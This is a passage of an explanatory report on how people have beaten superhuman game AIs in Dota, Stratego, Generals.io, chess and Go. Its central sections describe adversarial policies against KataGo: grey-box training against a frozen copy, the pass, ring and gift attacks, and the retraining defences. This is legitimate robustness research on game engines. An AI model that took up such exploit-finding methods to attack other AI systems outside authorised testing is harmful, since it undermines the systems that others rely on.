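From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone challenge the program online. The program played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215, or 99.4%. That percentage slightly overstates its strength, because 3,140 of the wins came from people abandoning the game, some before it had properly begun. People won 42, or 1%, of the 4,117 games they did not abandon.

These 42 wins were very unevenly spread. Berner and colleagues counted 29 winning teams, and GamesBeat reported that one team won ten games. The other 28 therefore shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once. ONE Esports reported that the leading team won its ten games in a row by "split-pushing", attacking buildings in different parts of the map at once instead of meeting the enemy in one big fight. Ten straight wins against a program that almost always won are very unlikely to be luck, so that team had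 a human advantage, at least over that version and under those rules.

The approach made sense against a program that relied heavily on group fights even in its final version. It also took a lot of skill. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told reporters that Dota players had worked together to catalogue every weakness in the program. PCGamesInsider.biz quotes him as saying that none of them found the kind of easy exploit that works against bots with hand-written rules. The 115 players who beat the program had an average rating of 6,500, and GamesBeat reported that 63% were in the game's top rank.

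Berner and colleagues used the same method to train a successor to OpenAI Five from scratch in two months. It won over 98% of its games against the Arena version of OpenAI Five. It is unknown whether split-pushing would have beaten the successor.

### Reaction speed and what each side could see

Berner and colleagues reported an average reaction time of 217 milliseconds for OpenAI Five. The game runs at 30 frames a second, and the program acted on every fourth frame after a further delay for computation, so it took 5 to 8 frames to respond. People take about 250 milliseconds to react to a simple visual signal in a laboratory, and probably longer during a Dota game. The average difference is small, but unlike the program, people react more slowly when several things happen at once.

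The program's view of the game was probably a bigger help. At every step, it received about 16,000 numbers describing everything its team could see, while a person has to move the screen and click on units to get the same information. Berner and colleagues did not think this distorted the matches much. A program that can watch the whole map at once should be unusually good at handling attacks in several places, so its losses to split-pushing are more likely to come from a gap in what it had learned than from missing information.

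AlphaStar had a similar advantage in its private matches, where it could see the whole visible map without moving a camera. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than MaNa's 390, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. But in some fights it briefly exceeded 1,000 precise actions a minute, which no person could match, so those results are poor evidence that it had the better strategy. MaNa won his live game against a version that had to move a camera. The restriction may have helped him, although AlphaStar could see the attack that it responded to badly.

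### Learning during a match

People who play a program several times can change their approach, while the program usually stays the same. OpenAI Five had a form of memory that let it respond to earlier events in the same game, but it did not learn from one game to the next. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that OpenAI switched off the bots' learning for the Arena event. In a post that Packt Hub (2019) reproduced, Brockman compared the program to an insect because it had instincts that could handle unexpected events but could not quickly pick up new skills.

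How quickly a person can learn to beat a fixed program depends on the kind of weakness it has. MaNa needed to see AlphaStar's whole army turn back only a few times before he could rely on it. A bias in a randomised strategy is much harder to detect. Suppose a poker player wants to know whether an opponent bluffs a third or half of the time. In ten revealed hands, the expected number of bluffs is 3.3 or 5, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. In 100 hands, it is 33 or 50, a difference that chance rarely produces. Players also see few of the hands they need, because an opponent who bluffs successfully does not have to show their cards.

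The professionals who played Libratus pooled thousands of hands a day, but its nightly calculations could fix a weakness before they had won much by exploiting it.

### Stratego with a fixed opponent

Stratego gave people a better chance to learn during a match. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are over 10^33 ways to arrange the pieces, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands for a hold'em player. The calculations that poker programs use to update their strategies during a hand are impractical on that scale.

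*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder et al., 2022) presented DeepMind's DeepNash, which used self-play to approximate an equilibrium and did no search during games. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon, and Google DeepMind (2022) reported that it reached an all-time top-three ranking there. According to Sokota and colleagues, its opponents on Gravon were far below the top level. They also did not know that they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for repeatable weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, people won 9 of 28 demonstration games against DeepNash, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it won.

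Sokota and colleagues then built a much stronger program, Ataraxos, for under $8,000 in computing. It also learned through self-play, but made smaller and smaller changes to its strategy as training went on, which damped the cycles that self-play can cause. During a game, a second network generates many predictions of the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program tests each possible move against them.

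The search assumes that the opponent will play like Ataraxos, so the program makes only limited changes to the strategy it learned in training. When the developers removed that limit, its rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it achieved with no search. The program had begun choosing moves that worked only against its own style of play.

In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion and by several measures the most successful player ever. He knew the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks, with time to prepare between games. He earned $100 per win and $50 per draw on top of a $1,000 fee. Vincent de Boer, another former world champion, considered the arrangement a large handicap for the program. Niemeijer won one game, drew four and lost 15. People at that year's world championship then won 2 of 40 demonstration games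 against the program.

The results were closer in Barrage, a shorter version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, where luck and bluffing matter more. Niemeijer won 21 of 50 games, with three draws, against a version of the program without search. He then played 50 more against the full program, which arranged its pieces the same way, and won 14, with five draws. His experience against the first version did not make up for the second's greater strength. In Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can move to, the top-ranked player won 4 of 20 games against the program in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025).

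Work on Stratego also narrowed the gap between the two designs. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes research that tested the long-held assumption that algorithms based on game theory would clearly beat general learning methods in games with hidden information. With careful tuning, the general methods did at least as well on standard test games.

### The 192 human wins at Generals.io

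Generals.io is a simple real-time strategy game on a grid of about 20 by 20 squares. Players spread across the map, build up armies and try to capture the square holding the opponent's general, which starts out hidden. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025) found that self-play alone led to an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. After Straka and Schmid added rewards for holding land and armies and trained the program against several versions of itself, it reached the top 25 on the public ladder.

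A year later, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, returned to plain self-play with much more computing power. They rewarded their new agent only for winning and trained it only against its current self. They deployed a version that averaged the network's settings over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, expecting this to preserve ways of beating opponents that the newest version no longer faced.

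The agent played unchanged on the public ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026. It topped all ten weekly standings in that period and won 877 of its 1,069 rated games against people, or 82%. Speed mattered less than in StarCraft II, because each player can make only one move every half second. The agent could still move on every turn, and it had an exact record of the opponent's total land and army over the last 512 turns. People see the same totals on a scoreboard but cannot remember them all.

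People won the other 192 games, and stronger players won more often:

| Opponent's rating | Games | Human wins | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 158 | 48 | 30% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 67 | 20% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 37 | 16% |
| Below 80 | 346 | 40 | 12% |

Three players accounted for 100 of the wins. Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the game's best player ever, won 65 of 249 games. Kongbai won 18 of 130, and shimatetsu won 17 of 42. The highest win rate among people who played at least ten games was 43% (9 of 21).

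Straka and colleagues released every replay but did not analyse how people won. The results suggest that most wins came from ordinary skill and luck. A player who had found a reliable trick should have been able to repeat it against an unchanging agent and do much better than their rating predicted, but nobody with at least ten games won even half of them. Luck could plausibly explain why players rated below 80 won 12% of the time, since a player who correctly guesses where the enemy general is hidden can win quickly.

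Practice did not give the leading players an advantage either. Mithraaaa still won only about a quarter of the games after playing more than 200. The same agent played both top players again between June and September. Mithraaaa won two of seven games and shimatetsu won one of eight. However, these players were competing on a ladder and had no tool to search systematically for flaws. Their results are therefore weak evidence of the agent's worst-case performance against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

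## 2022 to 2025: a method for beating superhuman Go programs

In 2022, researchers trained an adversarial policy for Go, which is a strategy made to beat one particular AI system and may be weak against everyone else. Their target was KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. David Wu introduced KataGo in 2019, and it learns by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that the policy won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was playing at a strength no professional can match, although a novice could beat the policy.

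KataGo's strength depends on how much it searches before each move, measured in visits, which are roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang and colleagues estimated that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that it passes the best human players at around 128 visits. They estimated its rating at 512 visits to be about 4,500, some 650 points above the top-ranked player of the time. Under the Elo formula, that player would be expected to score about 2% against it.

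### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

When looking ahead, a self-taught program normally predicts its opponent's replies by working out what it would play itself. The adversary instead gave the position to KataGo's own network and used the output as its prediction. This is called grey-box access, which means the attacker can run the network on any position and see the output, but cannot see the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this access. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

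The adversary started with random settings and would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo. The chess attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained had stopped learning because it kept losing. Wang and colleagues therefore began with a weak early version of KataGo that did no search, and switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary was winning most of its games. Once the adversary could beat the newest version, they gradually raised that version's search to 131,072 visits a move.

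Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single V100, a graphics chip common in AI research. KataGo's training had taken at least 15,881 days, so the attack used just under 14% as much computing power. The adversary needed about 1 million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. An earlier version, which had used 7.6% as much computing power as KataGo, already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

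### The pass attack

The first successful attack relied on passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. Human players then agree which stones could not have escaped capture and remove them before scoring. The computer rules in these games had no such step, so any stone still on the board counted.

The adversary took one corner and scattered stones around the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo estimated that it was about 135 points ahead on average, and passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. The adversary got the points for its corner, while its scattered stones prevented KataGo from scoring most of KataGo's territory. It won 99.9% of its games this way against KataGo without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

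This attack mattered less than the one that followed, mainly because KataGo no longer lost to it with a little search (32 visits). The attack also exploited a scoring rule that people would not apply, although KataGo had trained under it. Wang and colleagues blocked the attack with a simple patch that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But the patch created a new weakness. In some positions the best move is to pass, and another adversary learned to set these up so that the patched program had to make a move that lost its own stones.

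### The ring attack on the board

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program and found a much more serious weakness. They call the method the cyclic attack because it makes KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones.

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

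The adversary begins the attack by placing a small group of stones in an area that KataGo is likely to control. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that eventually connect into a ring. Meanwhile, the adversary loosely surrounds the ring from outside, then fills its liberties one by one while KataGo plays elsewhere. When the adversary fills the last liberty, KataGo loses the whole ring and usually the game.

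*Game analysis*, a page on the researchers' website, follows one game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move. The adversary's opening was so poor that KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% by move 9. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small square group that by normal standards was already lost. It started to surround KataGo's stones at move 74 and took more than 100 moves to finish. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones with moves that someone with only a few months' experience might have found. In most ring attacks, a person would capture the small group inside. KataGo did not save the ring and lost by 83.5 points.

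KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture. In one game, however, its estimate was 91% at move 248, under 1% at move 250 and over 99% at move 254. The estimate changed sharply three more times before the adversary captured the ring at move 273.

The attack worked even when KataGo searched far more than it needed to beat any person. The adversary used 600 visits a move in all these games:

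| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, each move takes over an hour on a good home computer. More search helped, but the adversary had learned to set traps that required looking further ahead to spot. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo 1 billion visits to find the right move in five positions it had lost from at 1 million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

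Yet the adversary was bad at Go. Tony Wang, a researcher on the project and a novice Go player, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played over 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats every professional, and a novice beats the adversary, which is the kind of cycle that a single Elo rating cannot represent.

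### Why the network misjudges a ring

Wu gave a likely explanation in a discussion of a February 2023 post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board in layers, and in each layer a point receives information only from the points right next to it. To count the liberties of a long group, the network probably passes a running total from stone to stone, adding new liberties along the way.

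This works for a line of stones, even one with branches, because every running total stops when it reaches an end. A ring has no end, so a total can go round twice and count the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties then appears to have 12, which makes the group look much safer than it is. To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already included. Wu estimated that large rings matter in fewer than one game in 1,000, so self-play did little to train the network to use a more complicated method.

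Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. When he edited positions to break the ring but left the rest unchanged, the misjudgement disappeared. Wang and colleagues found that changing a single stone to break a ring strongly altered a few parts of one layer of the network, and the same parts changed when Wu later trained KataGo on ring positions.

### Kellin Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then used it in his own games without computer help. *Human games* records that he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. He captured the ring in the other game too, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

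Pelrine also won after giving the same program nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a top professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, an independent program with a similar design, at 100,000 visits a move. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat several leading programs, including FineArt, from the Chinese company Tencent.

The February 2023 post advises readers to make a small group in the program's territory, let the program surround it, and lightly surround the program's stones in turn. They should then start filling liberties, even if they seem certain to lose the race to capture, because the program will often play elsewhere. The post also warns that most readers could not do this. Pelrine was a 6-dan amateur, a level the post compares to that of an international master in chess.

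### What a 3.5% win rate means

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). A weaker version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. A win rate of 3.5% looks like a failure, but the Elo formula shows that it is far too high for such a weak player:

0.035 = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

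10^(D/400) = 1/0.035 − 1 ≈ 27.6

D = 400 × log₁₀(27.6) ≈ 576

A player who scores 3.5% should therefore be about 576 points weaker than the opponent. The world's top player was rated 3,828 at the time, so a player who scored 3.5% against them would be rated about 3,250, among the top 250 in the world. ELF OpenGo was stronger than the top player, so the adversary's rating should have been even higher. Five wins are a small sample, but even a true win rate of 1% would imply a rating of about 3,030, which is still at a professional level.

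A real beginner would do far worse. Wang and colleagues estimated that Lee Sedol was about 2,070 points stronger than GnuGo, an old program that ranks 10 or 11 kyu on KGS. Under the formula, GnuGo would win fewer than one in 100,000 games against him. The adversary ranked below GnuGo, so its wins must have come from a specific flaw in its opponents. The researchers confirmed that all of these wins involved a ring.

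Pelrine seems to have adapted to other programs better than the adversary did. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The adversary played Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits, so the results are not directly comparable. The adversary was also at a clear disadvantage because it kept predicting that Leela Zero would play KataGo's moves, while Pelrine could respond to the moves Leela Zero actually played.

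### Three defences

Wu began training KataGo on ring positions in December 2022. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 games against a new version of KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested three defences more thoroughly. One was Wu's own approach, in which KataGo began a small share of its self-play games from ring positions that he had mostly chosen by hand. For another, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo would face a wider range of attacks. They also built a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. In each case, they trained new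 adversaries against the finished program:

| Defence | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
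| Nine rounds of training | Ring with a small group inside | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring with many exposed stones | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack used the superko rule instead of a ring. This rule forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly offers two stones, as if it could take one back after the adversary captures them. The adversary arranges the board so that superko forbids the recapture, giving the adversary time to save a group that should have been lost. In a game on the researchers' page *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo first offered two stones, harmlessly, at move 206. At move 344 the same mistake let the adversary save a group at the top of the board, and a repeat on the left from move 366 decided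 the game. The attack became much weaker above about 1,000 visits.

Wu added examples of the gift attack and the newer ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. Against the May 2024 version, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to zero, and the newer ring attack's fell from 65% to 3%. The attack with a larger ring then beat this version after additional training that used less than 1% as much computing as KataGo had.

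Over the nine rounds of training, improving KataGo's defence took 282 chip-days in total, while finding new attacks for it to train on took 5,114. Teaching KataGo to block a known attack took relatively little compute, but it did not learn a general defence against rings. To a person, the attacks from all nine rounds were much the same, and anyone who could stop one could almost certainly have stopped the others.

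The vision transformer's losses suggest that KataGo's mistakes did not come only from passing information between neighbouring points, as one part of Wu's explanation might imply. The new program does not have that restriction and played at about the level of a top professional, yet it made the same kind of mistake. In one position on a small board, it gave White an 80% chance of winning when Black was winning. After the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 2%. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, since copies of the same program may rarely use large rings against each other, and the losses are consistent with that part of Wu's explanation.

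The newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger and stronger networks that began to appear that month, so their results do not show whether ring attacks still beat the networks people use now.

### Whether these programs are superhuman

The February 2023 post argued that no Go program deserved to be called superhuman while strong amateurs could beat the best ones. A commenter called this misleading because people were only carrying out a strategy that a program had found, using perhaps 7% to 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. The post's author replied that this was no different from other computer preparation, and that if a player studied the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer and beat him with a move it had found, nobody would say the computer had beaten Carlsen. The commenter thought the case would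 be borderline if the player had also queried a simulation of Carlsen millions of times.

Both had a point because they were measuring different things. KataGo's average performance against ordinary opponents is far above any person's, but its worst-case performance is not. Tseng and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, under which a program is "human-robust" only if a person with ordinary skill could never step in and reliably do much better. KataGo fails this standard because an amateur could take over before the ring was lost and save the game. "Superhuman" accurately describes KataGo's rating, but it does not mean that KataGo avoids every mistake a person would.

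Human players may have exploitable habits too, but nobody has tested them in the same way, because nobody can play a million games against a professional whose play stays the same. However, people would be unlikely to keep losing to the same trick once someone had shown it to them.

### Whose advantage it was

An adversarial program discovered the ring attack, and people showed no advantage in finding the weakness behind it. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for about three years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness. The researchers had not heard of it either before the program found it.

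People did have an advantage in using the method. Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games meet the definition of a human advantage, provided that the player has studied the attack and the program has not trained against it. Tacit knowledge does not explain the wins well. Pelrine needed expert skill to carry out the attack, but experts with similar skill could not beat these programs without the method, and its key steps can be written as a short set of instructions. His success much better supports the explanation that people win by exploiting an opponent's fixed weakness.

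The advantage became harder to use after KataGo was retrained. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win with one of the newer ring attacks against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. With the larger ring, he won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. These wins show that a person could still beat KataGo, but not how reliably. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo did no search, and failed at 256 and 512 visits. This is probably because it requires a more precise balance between moves across the whole board than a person can judge.

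Pelrine added his own idea to the attack that took more than 20 attempts. He disguised his last threat against the ring as an ordinary attempt to capture other stones, so KataGo was less likely to check whether the ring was in danger. The adversary he was copying does not seem to have used this trick. But each new attack he tried came from an adversary's games, so his advantage still depended on machines finding the next weakness after Wu fixed the last one.

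## 2023 to 2026: how large a head start people need in chess and Go

Pelrine's wins exposed a weakness in KataGo, but they are weak evidence of how far ahead of people it is in ordinary play. Handicap matches measure that lead better. The stronger side gives up pieces or stones until both sides score about the same, and this head start is the amount of material that makes up for the gap in skill. In chess, the head start people need has grown a lot since 2023.

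### An amateur against Stockfish

A 2023 forum post, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, describes a small experiment in which its author, a casual player with an estimated rating of about 1,100, played Stockfish 14, an engine with an estimated rating of about 3,550. On equal terms, the Elo formula gave the author roughly one chance in 1.3 million. The author then removed some of Stockfish's pieces.

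| Stockfish plays without | Author's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 2 wins in 4 games |
| Rook | 1 win in about 50 games |
| Knight | No wins in a few games |

The author's plan was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every chance. By the usual piece values, a full set is worth 39 points and a set without the queen is worth 30, a lead of 30%. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the totals are 27 and 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. The plan worked badly with an extra rook. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so the author was in effect playing the opening on equal terms. By the time the rook became useful, Stockfish had usually won back most of the material.

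A head start is also worth more to a stronger player. The post quotes the American grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who thought an extra knight was worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that an extra knight makes little difference.

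The author was replying to Robert Miles, who had compared people fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster and argued that the details of such a fight don't matter because the amateur will lose. The author pointed out that the amateur wins if given an extra queen. No amount of intelligence can overcome a large enough shortage of resources.

That conclusion is reasonable, but Stockfish was a poor opponent for finding where the point lies. It looks for the best move against perfect replies, and against perfect replies a side without its queen loses whatever it plays. Its search therefore barely favors moves that set a human a hard problem over moves that allow another exchange. It also wasn't trained on games that start without a queen. Later reviewers of the post raised both objections, and one wrote that a new program, LeelaQueenOdds, had severely undermined the post's main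 result.

### How the Leela odds programs exploit people

LeelaQueenOdds is one of several versions of Leela Chess Zero, the self-taught program that Andrew Tang played in 2018. Volunteers adapted the program for handicap games, starting with a setting called contempt. The operator enters how much weaker the opponent is, and the program adjusts its estimates of winning, drawing and losing accordingly. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) suggested entering a rating difference of 250 points for games in which the program starts without a knight.

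The contempt setting made the program avoid forced exchanges, but its network was trained on games that began with all the pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the program played especially badly without its bishops. It seemed to play as if they were still on the board, and it did not account for the weaknesses their absence left in its pawn structure.

The developers then trained networks for particular handicaps. Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they started from a strong existing network and generated 100,000 to 500,000 games for each new one. In these games, Leela started without a piece against a network trained to imitate humans. Another developer said in the same discussion that the two never swapped colours. The new network therefore learned strong play for one colour and human play for the other. This lets the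 program look for positions where a person is likely to miss the right reply.

This made a large difference. Komodo Dragon had the best earlier record against grandmasters at knight odds, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the specialised Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial online match, with 15 minutes a side plus ten seconds per move.

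One remaining problem was that a longer normal search finds better replies for the opponent, so the program ends up preparing for someone who never makes a mistake. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) introduced a way to prevent this. The program examines the opponent's replies normally up to a set number of visits. It then freezes each reply's share of visits and keeps sampling replies in those proportions, even if further search shows that some are blunders.

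Suppose Leela can either play a quiet move with an expected score of 20% or set a trap with an expected score of 5% if the opponent finds the one good reply and 80% otherwise. A normal search soon spends nearly all its visits on the good reply and values the trap at about 5%, so Leela plays the quiet move. If the search instead fixes the share of visits at 60% for the good reply and 40% for the rest, it values the trap at 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 80%, or 35%, and Leela sets it.

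Joshi tested both kinds of search without a queen against the same opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with normal search | Wins with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the normal search, looking at more positions eventually made the program worse at handicap chess. Freezing the replies prevented this, and the programs gained about 150 Elo points against people online.

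The odds programs exploit human weaknesses, much as Wang and colleagues' adversary exploited KataGo's. People make similar enough mistakes that a general model of human play works against a player the program has never met. But unlike a program that is no longer being trained, people can learn from their losses. One forum member, who had won about 20% of some 1,400 games against the odds programs, had often allowed stalemate (a draw in which a player has no legal move) in winning endgames, but reported becoming much better at avoiding it.

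### The Jerusalem event

Most games against the odds programs are fast and casual, which favours the machine. A stricter test took place on 29 November 2025, when 19 strong players met at a Jerusalem chess club to play Leela online. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and the organisers paid for wins and draws. Leela moved at the speed of a fast game and ran on home computers, one of which handled up to 12 games at once. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, Leela started without a rook in 31 of the 38 games, of which it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

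Eighteen wins and eight draws make 22 points out of 31, or 71%. The opponents scored the other nine. Turning the Elo formula round gives the rating difference that corresponds to this score:

D = 400 × log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 155

The opponents' average rating was 2166, so Leela performed like a player rated 2166 + 155 = 2321. Someone with that rating should score about 50% against Leela at this handicap and time limit. That is a high rating, just above the 2300 that the FIDE Master title requires.

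The figure is approximate because luck could easily move it by 50 or 60 points either way over 31 games. Also, 12 of the 17 people who played at rook odds were aged between 12 and 23, and young players' ratings often lag behind their strength. Leela performed at 2417 against the nine titled players, partly because its search treats every opponent as good enough to score 50% at the given handicap, so it will accept an early draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players tended to take the draw, while stronger ones played on and sometimes lost. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a fair match at this time limit needs a player rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds.

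The five people who won did it by simplifying into endgames where their extra material was decisive, as the amateur had done against Stockfish, but they had much less room for error. Lichess scores accuracy by comparing a player's moves with an engine's. Nobody won with a score below 97%, while some people lost with scores of 90% to 92%. A high score partly results from keeping a winning position throughout the game, so it does not fully explain the wins. Few of the losses came from obvious blunders. Leela kept the position complicated and slowly reduced its disadvantage until one serious human mistake made the game close and a few smaller mistakes lost it.

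People do much better when they have time to find such mistakes. In games where each side had three minutes plus two seconds a move, Leela played without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. Their average rating was 2714, which gives Leela a performance rating of 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Leela played at blitz speed in both settings, so most of the difference comes from people playing better when they have time to check for traps. Longer games usually improve human play by about 500 points, and a larger gain makes sense against a program that sets so many traps.

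Individual matches fit this pattern. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players, lost 14–2 at knight odds with three minutes a side. Nakamura then lost 9½–4½ at rook odds and was surprised that the larger handicap had not helped more, according to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who had tested Deep Blue for IBM, played knight odds at a slow time limit in January 2025. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes an update that had him leading 4–3 with one game left, so he could no longer lose the match.

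The values of the pieces partly explain Nakamura's surprise. Kaufman estimates that at the start of a game a knight is worth about 3 times as much as the pawn in front of the king's bishop, a rook 4 times and a queen 8 times. A rook is usually valued at 5 pawns, but that value applies to endgames, when the rook has open lines to move along, and Leela's opponents have to reach an endgame first.

### Queen for knight

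In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive fast games when it gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move. After several days and hundreds more games, the American grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize with a score of 20–14. The international master Felix Xie had the next best result, 25–32, and no other grandmaster or international master came close to an even score at that time limit.

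Xiong had lost more games than he won on his first day. He said that playing many one-minute games against the queen-odds program had helped him, so his experience with this kind of opponent contributed to his win, along with his strength at fast chess.

Leela often played for closed positions, where its opponents could not easily make progress without giving back some of their extra material. Such positions had helped Kasparov against Fritz, but against Leela they used up the human's time. People needed more than 70 moves on average to win, and many failed to win endgames where they were still a piece ahead.

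### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In Go, the weaker player commonly takes Black and starts with extra stones as a handicap. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, played three games in Seoul against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), could not calculate during his turns. According to Efimenko's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the stones and extra time together were meant to give both sides roughly equal chances.

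Shin chose the handicap based on his practice games. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’* quotes him as saying that before the organisers approached him, he had never lost a practice game with three stones or won one with two. Once he prepared seriously, he began to win some with two. 박's *인류 최강 신진서, '2점 접바둑'으로 '최강 AI' 이길까* reports that he put his chances below 10% if the middle game turned into a fight, and at 60% to 70% or more if he could reach the endgame without one. He planned to avoid fighting and protect his 18 points.

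The plan failed in the first game, on 17 July. KataGo's second move approached one of Shin's corner stones from an unusual distance. Shin thought the move might have cost KataGo a point, but Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that it made a month of preparation useless. Shin kept his lead until a fight along the lower side, where he tried to split two of KataGo's groups with move 103 and the estimated winning chances turned against him for the first time. KataGo then captured five stones in the lower right corner. Shin resigned after 245 moves, about 29 points behind, with almost two hours left on his clock.

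Two days later, Shin tried to leave KataGo less of the board to play on. He steered the opening into a standard sequence of 53 moves that settled about a quarter of the board in roughly five minutes, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. Programs had popularised the sequence, and he played it without a mistake. In the middle of the game he abandoned his quiet plan and cut through a large white group in the centre. His estimated chance of winning started at 99% and fell to 89% at one point, but he won by 4.5 points. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he said afterwards he would not have made the cut if he had been short of time.

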